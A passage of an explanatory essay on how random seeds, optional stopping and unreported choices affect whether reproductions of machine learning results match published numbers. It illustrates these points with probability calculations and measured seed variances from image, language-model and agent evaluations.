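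The results are also weak evidence of how large a reproducer's own bugs are likely to be. Those bugs are new, in a script that perhaps only one person has read, and they can be very large, like the labelling fault that nearly quadrupled the loss in Wang and colleagues' example. The comparison in step 2 will catch a bug of that size unless another error offsets it, but it is poor at catching small ones.

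The study also has an accidental result about seeds. The team excluded three more bugs because a cloud computer shut down and lost the seed, so the two versions trained with different seeds. These comparisons showed significant differences. The effects of the seed and the bug can't be separated, but the seed is the more likely cause because the bug apparently had no effect in the 18 other comparisons. Trying another seed in step 4 of the algorithm may therefore change the score more than fixing a real bug.

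### What a match is worth

Now suppose the code has no bugs left and only the seed changes the score, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The true value is either the published 78.0 or 76.0, which is 2 standard deviations lower. The tolerance is still half a point, or half a standard deviation.

The researcher plans a single run. If the published 78.0 is correct, the score has a 38.3% chance of landing within half a standard deviation of it, which counts as a match. If the true value is 76.0, a match requires a score between 1.5 and 2.5 standard deviations above that value, which has a 6.1% chance. A match is therefore about 6.3 times as likely if the published number is correct (the likelihood ratio). After a match, someone who initially considered the two values equally likely should be 86% sure that the published number is correct.

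Suppose instead that the researcher keeps trying new seeds until one matches, and reports only the match. If each run has a chance p of matching, the chance of at least one match in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Maximum number of runs | Chance of a match if 78.0 is correct | Chance of a match if 78.0 is too high | How much a match favours "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 6% | 6.3 to 1 |
| 5 | 91% | 27% | 3.4 to 1 |
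| 10 | 99% | 46% | 2.1 to 1 |
| 30 | almost 100% | 85% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.8% | 1.0 to 1 |

If a researcher allows up to 30 runs and stops when one matches the published number, the match favours a correct reproduction over an incorrect one by about 1.2 to 1. Someone who was 50% confident that the reproduction was correct should become 54% confident. The match is nearly worthless as evidence because the researcher would probably have found one whether or not the reproduction was correct.

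The researcher has thrown away most of the evidence in the 30 runs. Suppose the researcher instead carries out all 30 and reports that 2 matched. We would expect 11 or 12 matches if the published number were correct, and about 2 if it were too high. Getting 2 matches is about 3,200 times as likely if the number is too high as if it is correct. Reporting the scores is better still, because the average of 30 runs has a standard error of only 0.18 points, which is small enough to distinguish an average near 76.0 from one near 78.0.

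Reporting even the number of runs needed to get a match would help. On average, the first match takes 2.6 runs if the published number is correct and 16.5 if it is too high. A match on the first run favours "correct" by 6.3 to 1, but a first match on the fifth run favours it by only 1.2 to 1. From the sixth run onwards, a first match is evidence against the published number. A first match on the tenth run favours "too high" by about 7 to 1, because the nine misses before it are also evidence.

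These ratios assume that the reproduction is faithful, and running more seeds can't reveal a bug that shifts every score. So odds of 3,200 to 1 are evidence that either the published number is wrong or the code is unfaithful, and the researcher still has to work out which.

Changes to the code also differ from fresh seeds because a repair can shift every later score in one direction. A researcher may have a good reason to leave earlier runs out of the average, such as a bug that scrambled the labels and made the scores useless as evidence about the paper, but missing the published number is not a good reason.

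### Optional stopping

Statisticians have long worried about a similar habit called optional stopping, in which the results so far determine when an experiment ends. Suppose a medical researcher tests whether a drug works after every few patients and stops as soon as the result is statistically significant at the 5% level. If the drug does nothing, any one test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm across several tests is higher.

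A researcher who can keep testing for ever will sooner or later get a significant result with conventional significance tests. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, lists Anscombe's 1954 paper among the early discussions of this argument. But real experiments end, and for years there was no good answer to how bad the problem is in one of ordinary length. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe took up this question in 1969. They asked how likely a significant result is within the first 50 tests, whether the risk becomes noticeable only after a very large number of tests, and what repeated testing does when there is a real effect. They studied yes-or-no outcomes, normally distributed measurements and exponentially distributed ones.

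Ten unadjusted tests of accumulating data are enough to raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to nearly 20%, according to one of McPherson's later results, cited in the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*. A threshold of 1.07% for each test would have kept the overall rate at 5%, and planned sequential trials use corrections of this sort.

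Fletcher describes simulations by Simmons and colleagues in which just one extra look at the data raised the false-positive rate by about half. The simulated psychologist collected 20 observations per group, tested them, and, if the result wasn't significant, added 10 more per group and tested again.

A reproducer who reruns until something matches, then reports only the latest run, is in a worse position than the medical researcher because the earlier runs are discarded. The researcher keeps all the earlier patients in the data, so the ten tests overlap heavily and the false alarm rate reaches only 20%. Ten tests on separate sets of patients, with each set discarded after its test, would produce at least one false alarm 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% of the time.

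The reproducer also differs from the medical researcher in hoping to find agreement rather than a difference. Agreement with a wrong number gets harder to maintain as data accumulate. Suppose the true value is 76.0 and the reproducer stops when the average of *all* the runs so far is within half a point of 78.0. The chance of meeting this condition is 6.1% after one run, 1.7% after two and about 0.5% after three. The chances for all runs add up to less than 9%, however long the reproducer continues. When the reproducer discarded each run that missed, the chance of stopping within 30 runs was 85%.

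For seeds, stopping when the result matches the published number is fairly harmless if every run stays in the average. This matters because some statisticians argue that stopping rules are harmless in general.

### The argument that stopping rules don't matter

Fletcher illustrates the argument with fruit flies. Two biologists want to know whether white-eyed and red-eyed flies are equally common. One decides to catch 12 flies, and the other decides to keep catching them until 3 have red eyes. Both happen to end up with 9 white-eyed flies and 3 red-eyed ones. A one-sided significance test gives the first biologist a p-value of 0.07 and the second 0.03, so only the second can reject equal numbers at the 5% level. The p-values differ only because they include the probability of more extreme results that didn't occur, and the stopping rule determines what those results could have been.

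Many people find this absurd, since the biologists saw the same flies. If a fraction θ of the population has white eyes, the probability of the first biologist's data is 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ and the probability of the second's is 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³. The formulas differ only by a constant, which cancels when we compare any two values of θ. For both biologists, the data are 4.8 times as likely if three-quarters of the flies have white eyes as if half do.

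According to the likelihood principle, this comparison of probabilities contains all the evidence that the data provide about θ. The reason for stopping is therefore irrelevant, unless the choice of stopping rule gives separate information about θ. Berger and Wolpert (1988) defend this view at book length in *The likelihood principle*. Fletcher quotes an earlier statement of it by Edwards and colleagues, who say experimenters may stop when they are tired, when the telephone rings, or when they feel they have proved their point.

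At a meeting in 1959, Peter Armitage, who later worked on the repeated-testing problem, accepted that likelihood ratios ignore the stopping rule but considered this a point against them. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962) records the discussion. If someone deliberately stops once the result is far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". He asked whether a determined Bayesian could also be sure of reaching any conclusion by going on long enough.

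Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, replied that this was as impossible as a perpetual-motion machine. His example was an urn that contains either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. A zealot wants to prove that the urn is mostly red, and keeps drawing balls, putting each one back, until the likelihood ratio exceeds 10. Each red ball multiplies the ratio by 3 and each black one divides it by 3, so the zealot needs to get three reds ahead. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever getting that far ahead is 1 in 27. More generally, with two definite hypotheses, the chance of ever reaching 10 to 1 in favour of the false one is at most 1 in 10.

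Savage's result is reassuring for a reproducer who keeps every run. If the true value is 76.0 rather than the published 78.0, they have at most a 10% chance of getting 10-to-1 evidence for 78.0, however many runs they do.

But it offers no protection when someone discards runs. In Savage's example, each black ball counts against the zealot's claim. If the zealot restarts the tally after every black ball, three reds will eventually come up in a row, even from a mostly black urn, and the zealot can then report a ratio of 27 to 1 based on real draws. A researcher who reports only the seed that matched is doing the same thing.

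The likelihood principle doesn't justify this. Under the principle, two people with the same data have the same evidence. A researcher who planned one run and matched can report "my only run matched", which has probability p. A researcher who was prepared to try 30 seeds and mentions only the match is reporting that at least one of up to 30 runs matched, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^30. These are different data with different likelihood ratios, 6.3 to 1 and 1.2 to 1, so treating the second report as if it were the first means using the wrong likelihood.

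Senn (2008) discusses the statistician Philip Dawid's observation that Bayesians need not correct for having chosen what to look at after seeing the data. Dawid's reason is that their conclusions already take all the data into account. A reader who sees only the chosen run can't take the other runs into account.

George Barnard, who had introduced Savage to the idea that stopping rules are irrelevant, had partly changed his mind by the 1959 meeting. He still accepted the idea for choosing between fully specified hypotheses, but he now thought the stopping rule mattered when checking a single hypothesis with no stated alternative. If someone tried to demonstrate extrasensory perception by continuing until the result reached a one-in-ten-thousand significance level, Barnard would look at how long it had taken. Reproducers are usually checking a single hypothesis too, because they ask whether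 their score agrees with 78.0 without saying what else the true value might be.

Savage answered that the telepathy case had a clear enough alternative, a score somewhat above chance. The same seems true of reproductions, where the obvious alternative is that the real score is lower than the published one. Barnard's test and Savage's would then both use the number of failed attempts, which a report of the match alone leaves out.

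Stopping rules are disputed even when researchers report everything. The blog post *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025) restates the case against ignoring them, which is that the real significance level is the probability of getting a nominally significant result at any of the stopping points, so a p-value that ignores the earlier looks isn't a relevant measure of the evidence. Fletcher tries to make a similar complaint without relying on p-values. Suppose either 50% or 60% of the flies have white eyes, and the biologist stops as soon as the data favour 60%, or after seven flies. If the truth is 50%, the data end up favouring 60% about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who looks at a single fly. Fletcher thinks this difference in reliability should affect how much the result counts.

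This challenge is fair, but the 73% figure sounds more alarming than it is. When the biologist stops in favour of 60%, the likelihood ratio is always between 1.06 and 1.2 to 1, so a Bayesian could reply that the procedure often misleads people, but only very slightly. The dispute is still open, but a reproducer doesn't have to settle it, because reporting every run and the reason for stopping gives both sides the information they need.

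### Giving up

In practice the loop has a second exit, because a researcher whose score won't agree eventually runs out of time, money or interest.

In the example with seeds, suppose the researcher gives up after ten misses. Ten straight misses happen less than 1% of the time if the published number is correct, but 54% of the time if it is too high. Giving up therefore favours "too high" by about 67 to 1, while a match within ten runs favours "correct" by only 2.1 to 1. Abandoned attempts are much stronger evidence than matches, but researchers are probably less likely to write them up.

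Raff tried to learn from the reproductions he had abandoned by using survival analysis. The method comes from medicine, where researchers estimate how long patients live even though some are still alive when the study ends. These patients are "right-censored", meaning the researchers know only that they survived for at least a certain time. Raff treated his abandoned reproductions as right-censored too, and estimated how features of a paper speed up or slow down its reproduction.

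Raff's model predicted reasonably well which of two papers would be reproduced first, scoring 0.73 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5, and a more flexible version reached 0.80. He graded readability by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a full implementation, with one reading earning "excellent" and six or more earning "low". He reproduced papers he graded excellent about 4.5 times as fast, while those he graded low took 3.7 times as long. These differences are partly built into the grading, because a paper that took him a long time would tend to get a low grade for that reason alone.

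The analysis reveals little about when Raff gave up, because he had no record of how long he spent on his failures. He assigned each of them the average time for the successes, on the assumption that he had probably spent longer on the failures. Using the median instead gave qualitatively similar results. The times are also based on calendar dates, although he did not work on the papers continuously.

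Survival analysis also normally assumes that dropping out is unrelated to how close the event was. A medical study would overestimate survival if patients left just before they died. If Raff tended to abandon papers when they began to look hopeless, his failures were further from success than the analysis assumes.

A more basic problem is that this approach treats a wrong published number as one that just takes longer to reproduce. With enough attempts, some run will match any number within the range of the noise. In the example with seeds, a number that is two points too high takes 16.5 runs to match on average, and a correct one takes 2.6. A survival analysis of those attempts would record both papers as reproduced and the first as about six times as difficult.

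One of Raff's findings bears on which papers get those extra attempts. Papers whose authors had released code took him less time to reproduce, even though he didn't use the code. He suspects this is because he put in more effort when he was more confident that the results would hold up. The evidence for this is weak, because the effect was about 1.5-fold and not statistically significant in the simpler model, and authors who release code may also write clearer papers.

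If his suspicion is right, though, researchers try longest to match the numbers they trust most. They might give a wrong number five runs if they doubt the paper and thirty if they trust it, which would raise the chance that at least one run matches from 27% to 85%.

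## How far a change of seed can move a result

In the earlier seed example, the published number was 2 standard deviations above the true value, and a researcher who kept trying new seeds would probably match it within 30 runs. If the published number had been 10 standard deviations away, trying new seeds would have been hopeless. How far a new seed can move a score therefore depends on how much scores vary from run to run, which differs enormously between experiments.

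### The best of k runs

As before, if each run has a chance p of reaching the target, at least one of k independent runs reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, because all k fall short with probability (1 − p)^k. If scores follow a normal distribution, a run lands 2 or more standard deviations above the average 2.3% of the time. Ten runs then have a 21% chance of reaching a target at that height, and 30 runs have about a 50% chance. With a tolerance of half a standard deviation, a run needs to be only 1.5 standard deviations above the average. That raises p to 6.7%, and ten runs are enough for an even chance. (These figures are slightly higher than the earlier ones because they also count scores that overshoot the target.)

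| Height of the target above the average | Chance per run | Runs for an even chance | Runs with a tolerance of half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 510 | 110 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 22,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 2.4 million | 200,000 |

Each extra standard deviation above the mean takes far more runs to reach than the one before. The best of 10 runs is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above it.

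The table assumes that the runs are independent, that only the seed changes between them, and that scores are normally distributed. The last assumption matters most when the target is far from the average, because scores can look normal near the average and still include more or fewer extreme values than a normal distribution predicts.

Calculating the chance that a rerun beats a published best score doesn't require a normal distribution. Suppose the authors ran m seeds and published the best score, and a reproducer runs the same code with k new seeds. Each of the m + k runs is equally likely to be the highest, so the reproducer has a k/(k + m) chance of beating the published number. If the authors tried ten seeds, a single rerun falls short 91% of the time. The chance that at least one rerun beats the number is 50% with ten reruns and 75% with thirty.

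### Ten thousand seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, at 30 seconds a run. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The lowest score was 89.01% and the highest 90.83%, a gap of 1.82 points. Picard notes that the computer vision community widely considers a gap of that size significant, and that it can be an argument for publication at very selective venues.

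If these 10,000 scores were normally distributed, the lowest and highest should be around 89.13% and 90.91%. The actual lowest and highest were both slightly lower, so the normal assumption holds up reasonably well to about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, the side that matters to someone trying to get a higher score.

To check whether the spread came from stopping the training too early, Picard trained 500 seeds for twice as long. Accuracy stopped improving after 25 passes through the data, and the spread between seeds stayed the same from then on, with a final standard deviation of 0.20 points.

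Picard also ran 50 seeds for each of three models on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Training that many models from scratch would have taken too much computation, so all the runs of a model started from the same pretrained weights, except in the last layer. The standard deviations were about 0.1 points, and the best and worst seeds differed by less than half a point. Picard suspected that sharing the pretrained weights led these results to understate the effect of the seed.

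Jordan (2023) later trained 1,000 ImageNet models from scratch for *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions* and found a standard deviation of 0.118 points. Jordan used a smaller network, so the comparison isn't exact, but the shared starting weights don't seem to have hidden much variation.

### Searching for lucky seeds by accident

Few researchers try 10,000 seeds on purpose. Picard was more worried about what he calls "an implicit scan of seeds". Researchers change hyperparameters and code many times during a project, and the result of each rerun reflects new random variation as well as the change, so they can find a lucky run without trying to.

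A result can move even when the seed is fixed. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier twice with every source of randomness held constant, changing only one starting weight in the second run by the smallest amount the computer could represent, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the data and by 10.42 points after three. The gap then narrowed, and the finished models scored 90.0% and 90.12%.

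Over many such runs, these tiny changes produced about as much variation in final scores as changing the seed. Summers and Dinneen also varied the ordinary sources of randomness one at a time, with 100 runs for each. Changing only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.23 points, changing only the data order gave 0.25, and changing everything together gave 0.26. Rounding differences in a low-level software library alone gave 0.22.

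Jordan repeated the experiment with one weight multiplied by 1.001. After a long training run, the altered and unaltered models made different predictions on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for models with different seeds. The effect was weaker in short runs, which have less time to diverge.

Almost any edit that affects the arithmetic will change the score as a new seed would, even if it makes the method no better or worse. Suppose a researcher makes ten such edits and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. Including the original run, there are 11 scores. The second has a 1/2 chance of being the highest so far, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on up to 1/11. These chances add up to about 2, so the researcher will find about two "fixes" on average, although none of the edits improved the method. The final score will be, on average, about 1.6 standard deviations above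 the true mean.

A useless edit is more likely to look like a fix when the first run was unlucky, and an unlucky run is also what prompts a reproducer to look for bugs. If the first score is 1 standard deviation below average, a useless edit will be followed by a higher score 84% of the time. The researcher can expose a false fix by running the code several times with the edit and several times without it, because only a real fix changes the average.

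### Getting a false improvement from identical runs

Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, simulated deliberately selecting lucky seeds, which they call seed hacking. They focused on differentially private training, which adds random noise so that the model reveals little about any one training example, but also tested ordinary training without this noise.

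In one study, researchers fine-tuned a pretrained image model on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds, then used the runs to simulate comparisons between two methods. In each trial, they drew 10 of the 500 runs at random and kept the best three as the "proposed method". Three more runs, chosen at random, served as the "baseline". Both groups came from the same method, so any apparent improvement was false.

Under a common informal rule, a new method counts as better if its average minus its standard deviation is higher than the baseline's average plus its standard deviation. For ordinary training, this rule gave a false improvement in 345 of 1,000 trials. A paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference between matched scores is larger than chance would explain, gave false improvements in 141. Bao and Bindschaedler would expect about 50 if nobody selected the seeds.

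That 50 comes from the t-test's 5% threshold. The informal rule has no such threshold, but with three normally distributed scores on each side and no selection, its error rate is 4% to 7%, depending on which formula the researcher uses for the standard deviation. So 50 is a fair comparison for both tests, and selecting three runs out of ten made the informal rule wrong at least five times as often.

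With a lot of privacy noise, the false improvements rose to 402 by the informal rule and 191 by the t-test. This increase is smaller than one might expect, given that the standard deviation was more than ten times as large, at 0.23 points instead of 0.02. Both tests measure a difference relative to how much the scores vary, so selecting seeds can produce false improvements even when scores hardly vary.

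The best three of ten runs average about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, which is only 0.02 points in the ordinary training runs. Someone comparing two methods can use that to claim a "significant" improvement, but it can't close a half-point gap to a published score. Seed hacking is therefore a greater danger when the aim is to beat a baseline than to match a fixed number.

### Whether a lucky seed stays lucky

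If one seed scores 95% and another 94%, the first hasn't necessarily produced a better model. Jordan tested whether such differences reflect model quality by training a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and some seeds exceeded 95%. He then split the 10,000 test images into two halves and checked whether the runs that did well on one half also did well on the other.

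The quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second half, and the best run from the first half was no better than average there.

Jordan explains this by showing that the models' errors are almost independent. Whether a run mislabels one picture says almost nothing about whether it will mislabel another. A run is therefore like tossing 10,000 biased coins, one for each test picture. If a share eᵢ of runs get picture i wrong, and there are n pictures, the standard deviation of the accuracy should be

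√(Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)) / n

This gives 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Jordan estimates that the models' accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points, so nearly all the variation between seeds comes from the particular pictures in the test set. A reproducer who reaches a target with a lucky seed usually hasn't trained a better model, and the same is true of original authors who published their highest-scoring run.

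For problems with only two possible answers, Jordan derives an even simpler approximation, √(error rate / 2n). It applies to models that have trained fully and whose runs are well calibrated as a group, meaning that of the pictures 30% of runs call cats, about 30% really are cats. A researcher can use the formula before running any extra seeds.

Suppose the classifier that scored 75.5% chooses between two labels. With 1,000 test pictures, the standard deviation across seeds should be about 1.1 points. The published result of 78.0% is then 2.3 standard deviations away, and about 60 runs would give an even chance that at least one reaches it. With 10,000 test pictures, the standard deviation falls to 0.35 points and the published result is 7 standard deviations away, so no realistic number of seeds would be enough.

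Jordan found exceptions. The scores of models that had made only four passes through the CIFAR-10 data had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, almost all of it from real differences in quality. He also trained BERT-large, a language model, 1,000 times to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. Its test scores had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, and he attributes 2.08 points to real differences between the models. For the smaller BERT-base, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. The ImageNet models also showed real differences when they had to label pictures unlike their training data, such as sketches.

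When results vary with the seed, someone who wants a good model can sensibly train several and keep the best. But a reproducer wants to know what the method usually produces, and one good model out of thirty doesn't show that.

### When the seed matters more than the method

Accuracy is fairly stable across seeds. Certified robustness, which Le and Cao (2026) studied in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, is much less stable. It is the share of test inputs for which a program can prove that no change to the input, up to a chosen small size, will change the model's answer.

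Researchers trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, changing only the seed and stopping each when it reached 99.4% accuracy. The ten accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but certified robustness for one size of input change averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. A reproducer nearly 30 points short of a published figure would have an even chance of reaching it within about four runs with different seeds.

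Le and Cao repeated the experiment on the task of detecting frost in images of the surface of Mars. The standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for certified robustness. They compared the 11.8-point figure with 11 papers that claimed to improve certified robustness by 2 to 10 points, none of which reported confidence intervals.

This comparison suggests that the 11 improvements could have been luck, but it doesn't show that they were. Le and Cao tested only ten seeds and 100 inputs per model, and the 28.9 and 11.8 are the largest values they found across several sizes of change. They also used ordinary training, whereas many of the 11 papers propose special methods for training robust networks, and results from these might vary less. Still, the evidence is strong enough that nobody should trust a single-seed result in this area.

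They also followed Jordan in splitting the test inputs in half. On the digits, seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.966. On the Mars images, the correlations ranged from 0.311 to 0.834. So a lucky seed can produce a network that really is more robust, unlike the lucky seeds in Jordan's main experiment, but this varies too much between datasets to rely on.

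### Language models and agents

A language model usually picks each piece of text at random from several likely candidates, so one trained model can answer the same question differently each time. The evaluation seed fixes these choices. Trying another one requires no training, so searching for a lucky evaluation seed takes much less compute than searching for a lucky training seed.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of test questions and a part that comes from the model's random answers. If a reproducer uses the same questions as the original paper, only the second part can cause a gap, so the spread across seeds is the right basis for judging it. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, calls this spread the wrong basis for judging whether two models differ because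 the choice of questions matters more, but that reason does not apply when the questions are the same.

Scores on short tests can vary widely from seed to seed. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models on mathematics problems with 20 seeds each. One of their tests, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds.

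The upper end of that range, 15 points, looks too high. If a model answers 30 problems independently, the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points, the value for 30 fair coin tosses. The 15 may be the gap between the best and worst seeds' scores. In the same paper's main results, which come from ten seeds and settings tuned for each model, no standard deviation on AIME'24 is above 8.9 points, and most are between 3 and 7.

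Chance can move a score by several points. A small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs. Someone who ran it four times would have about an even chance of getting at least one score 5 or more points above that average. On a test of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also reran several models that other researchers had built by training this model further. One group had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the reruns showed no statistically significant improvement. Luck on a short test and differences in the evaluation setup may each explain part of the original gains.

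Averaging removes most of this noise. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores on the same 30 problems, each averaged over 32 answers per problem. Repeating the whole procedure with new seeds gave standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points, about what one would expect from a single-run standard deviation of 4.8 points (4.8/√32 = 0.85). A published average of 32 answers therefore varies much less than a single run, and a reproducer who compares the two will often miss the published number because of the single run's noise alone.

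Scores vary less between runs when the test is larger and the model's answers are less random. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a group of Arabic-centred language models, ran each model three times on every benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point. The most variable benchmark had 100 questions and an average standard deviation of 3.1 points. In the *VANTAGE-Bench* evaluation, where the model always chose the most likely continuation, the standard deviation was below half a point on all five tasks measured.

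Choosing the most likely continuation does not reduce variation between training runs, however. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a team that trained one model repeatedly with different seeds and tested it on the same 1,000 questions each time. The variation between training runs was about twice the ±3.4 points that the team had attributed to the choice of questions. Until then, the team had treated differences between single runs as real effects. For the method in the *Consensus* paper, by contrast, three training runs had a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

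Two measurements of the same system may not be equally noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines tests of sparse autoencoders, tools for finding interpretable features inside a language model. Rerunning one kind of test on the same autoencoder gave a standard deviation of 3% to 6% of the score. For another kind, whose scores were sometimes close to zero, the standard deviation was 16% to 39% of the score.

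AI agents act in many steps, so an early difference can change everything that follows. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems. They used two scaffolds (the programs that let a model use tools) and two levels of randomness, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. For each combination, the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

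Setting the models to always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) didn't reduce the spread in results. Rounding and the way servers group requests still produced small differences. In one pair of runs, a model generated identical text for the first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

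Bjarnason and colleagues also tested whether the scores were normally distributed, and 11 of the 12 combinations passed. With ten runs per combination, the test could detect only large departures from normality, so the results give some support for using the formula on targets 1 or 2 standard deviations away, but almost none for targets further out.

Their results also show that the score depends heavily on whether the researcher selects whole runs or individual attempts. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the best of five complete runs should score about 36%. But if a problem counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the score rises to 52.9%. This is a legitimate measure if the researcher labels it correctly. Someone who reruns only the failed problems, perhaps because the failures looked like technical glitches, can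 end up reporting something close to it without noticing.

Scores on single tasks are the least stable. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. The models tested are no longer among the strongest. The spread should shrink as agents' scores approach 100%, because a task that an agent always solves adds no variation, but it will return with harder benchmarks.

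### Targets that no seed will reach

It's easy to come away from all this thinking that a patient researcher can hit almost any number by changing the seed. The measured standard deviations show where that is true. The table uses the best-of-k formula to estimate how many runs would give an even chance of gaining 1 point, or the 2.5 points that separate 75.5% from 78.0%:

| Experiment | Standard deviation | Runs to gain 1 point | Runs to gain 2.5 points |
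|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (Picard) | 0.10 | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy (Picard) | 0.23 | 100,000 | Out of reach |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, ordinary training from scratch (Bao and Bindschaedler) | 0.68 | 9 | 5,900 |
| Agent on 500 software problems (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 1.5 | 2 | 14 |
| Language model on 30 mathematics problems (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | 4.8 | 1 | 2 |
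| Certified robustness on MNIST (Le and Cao) | 28.9 | 1 | 1 |

A 1-point gap on ImageNet is about 10 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, a run has less than one chance in 10²² of being that lucky. The exact figure is unreliable, but luck with the seed is still a very unlikely explanation for the gap. None of Picard's 150 ImageNet runs was more than 0.26 points from its model's average. Jordan's larger set of runs also fitted the coin-tossing model closely, so extreme results should be very rare. The claim that a change of seed can produce almost any result is false here, though it is close to true for a single run on 30 mathematics problems.

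The standard deviation in one CIFAR-10 row is three times that in the other because the networks and training procedures differ. A reproducer therefore can't look up the spread by dataset and has to measure it for the specific experiment.

A few runs give a poor estimate of how much a result varies with the seed. Bao and Bindschaedler ran one private training method three times and got an average of 68.88%, with a spread of 1.62 points. The method's authors had reported 70.1%, with a spread of 0.20 points. If both spreads are standard deviations, the gap of 1.22 points is 6 standard deviations by the original authors' figure and less than 1 by the reproducers'. More runs would be very unlikely to reach the published number if the original figure is right, but about three might be enough if the reproducers' figure is. An estimate from only three runs can easily be half or double the true standard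 deviation.

A small, well-measured spread across seeds helps with diagnosis. If a researcher starts 1 point short on ImageNet and later matches the published number, either a repaired error or a different setting moved the average, because the spread across seeds is too small to explain the change.

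## How unreported choices widen the range of reachable numbers

Papers often leave many settings unreported, so a researcher reproducing a result has to guess them. Changing these settings can shift the average score, around which results vary from seed to seed. The researcher can therefore reach numbers that no amount of rerunning with new seeds would produce.

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the usual term, "researcher degrees of freedom", for the decisions researchers have to make while collecting and analysing data, such as which observations to leave out. Researchers rarely make all of these decisions beforehand, which leaves room for p-hacking. In about 30 psychology articles, Simmons and colleagues found many different rules for discarding suspiciously fast reactions. Some researchers dropped the fastest 2.5%, while others dropped anything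 under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the nicest result, and may sincerely believe the justification.

"False-Positive Psychology" (Simmons et al., 2011) simulated experiments with no real effect in which a researcher could choose between outcome measures, add participants, control for gender, or drop one of three conditions. Each option alone raised the false-positive rate from 5% to between 7.7% and 12.6%. All four together raised it to 60.7%. This is more than the sum of the four separate rates (41.5%) because each option can be combined with every version of the others, which multiplies the number of possible analyses.

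### What a reproducer gets to choose

Someone reproducing a machine learning paper may have to settle:

- the learning rate and its schedule (how the rate changes during training);
- preprocessing, such as how to resize and crop pictures;
- which checkpoint to score, since training usually saves several copies of the model and the last isn't always the best;
- the versions of the software libraries;
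- for a language model, the prompt format, meaning the wording and layout around each question;
- the scoring code, which turns the model's output into a number;
- the tolerance.

The tolerance is the odd one out because it doesn't affect the score, only whether the score counts as a match.

If a paper gives a learning rate of 0.001, a reproducer who uses 0.0003 has departed from the paper and ought to say so. If the paper gives no learning rate, both values are consistent with it, and nobody can call either a mistake. The reproducer still has to pick a value, and if they can see the score while picking, they will find it hard not to prefer the one that brings it closer to the published 78.0%.

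### Sixty-four versions of one experiment

Suppose the paper on the image classifier leaves six yes-or-no choices open, and each one moves the score up or down by 0.3 points. There are 2⁶ = 64 possible pipelines. The total shift depends only on how many of the six choices go up:

| Choices that go up | Total shift | Number of pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.8 | 1 |
| 1 | −1.2 | 6 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 15 |
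| 3 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | +0.6 | 15 |
| 5 | +1.2 | 6 |
| 6 | +1.8 | 1 |

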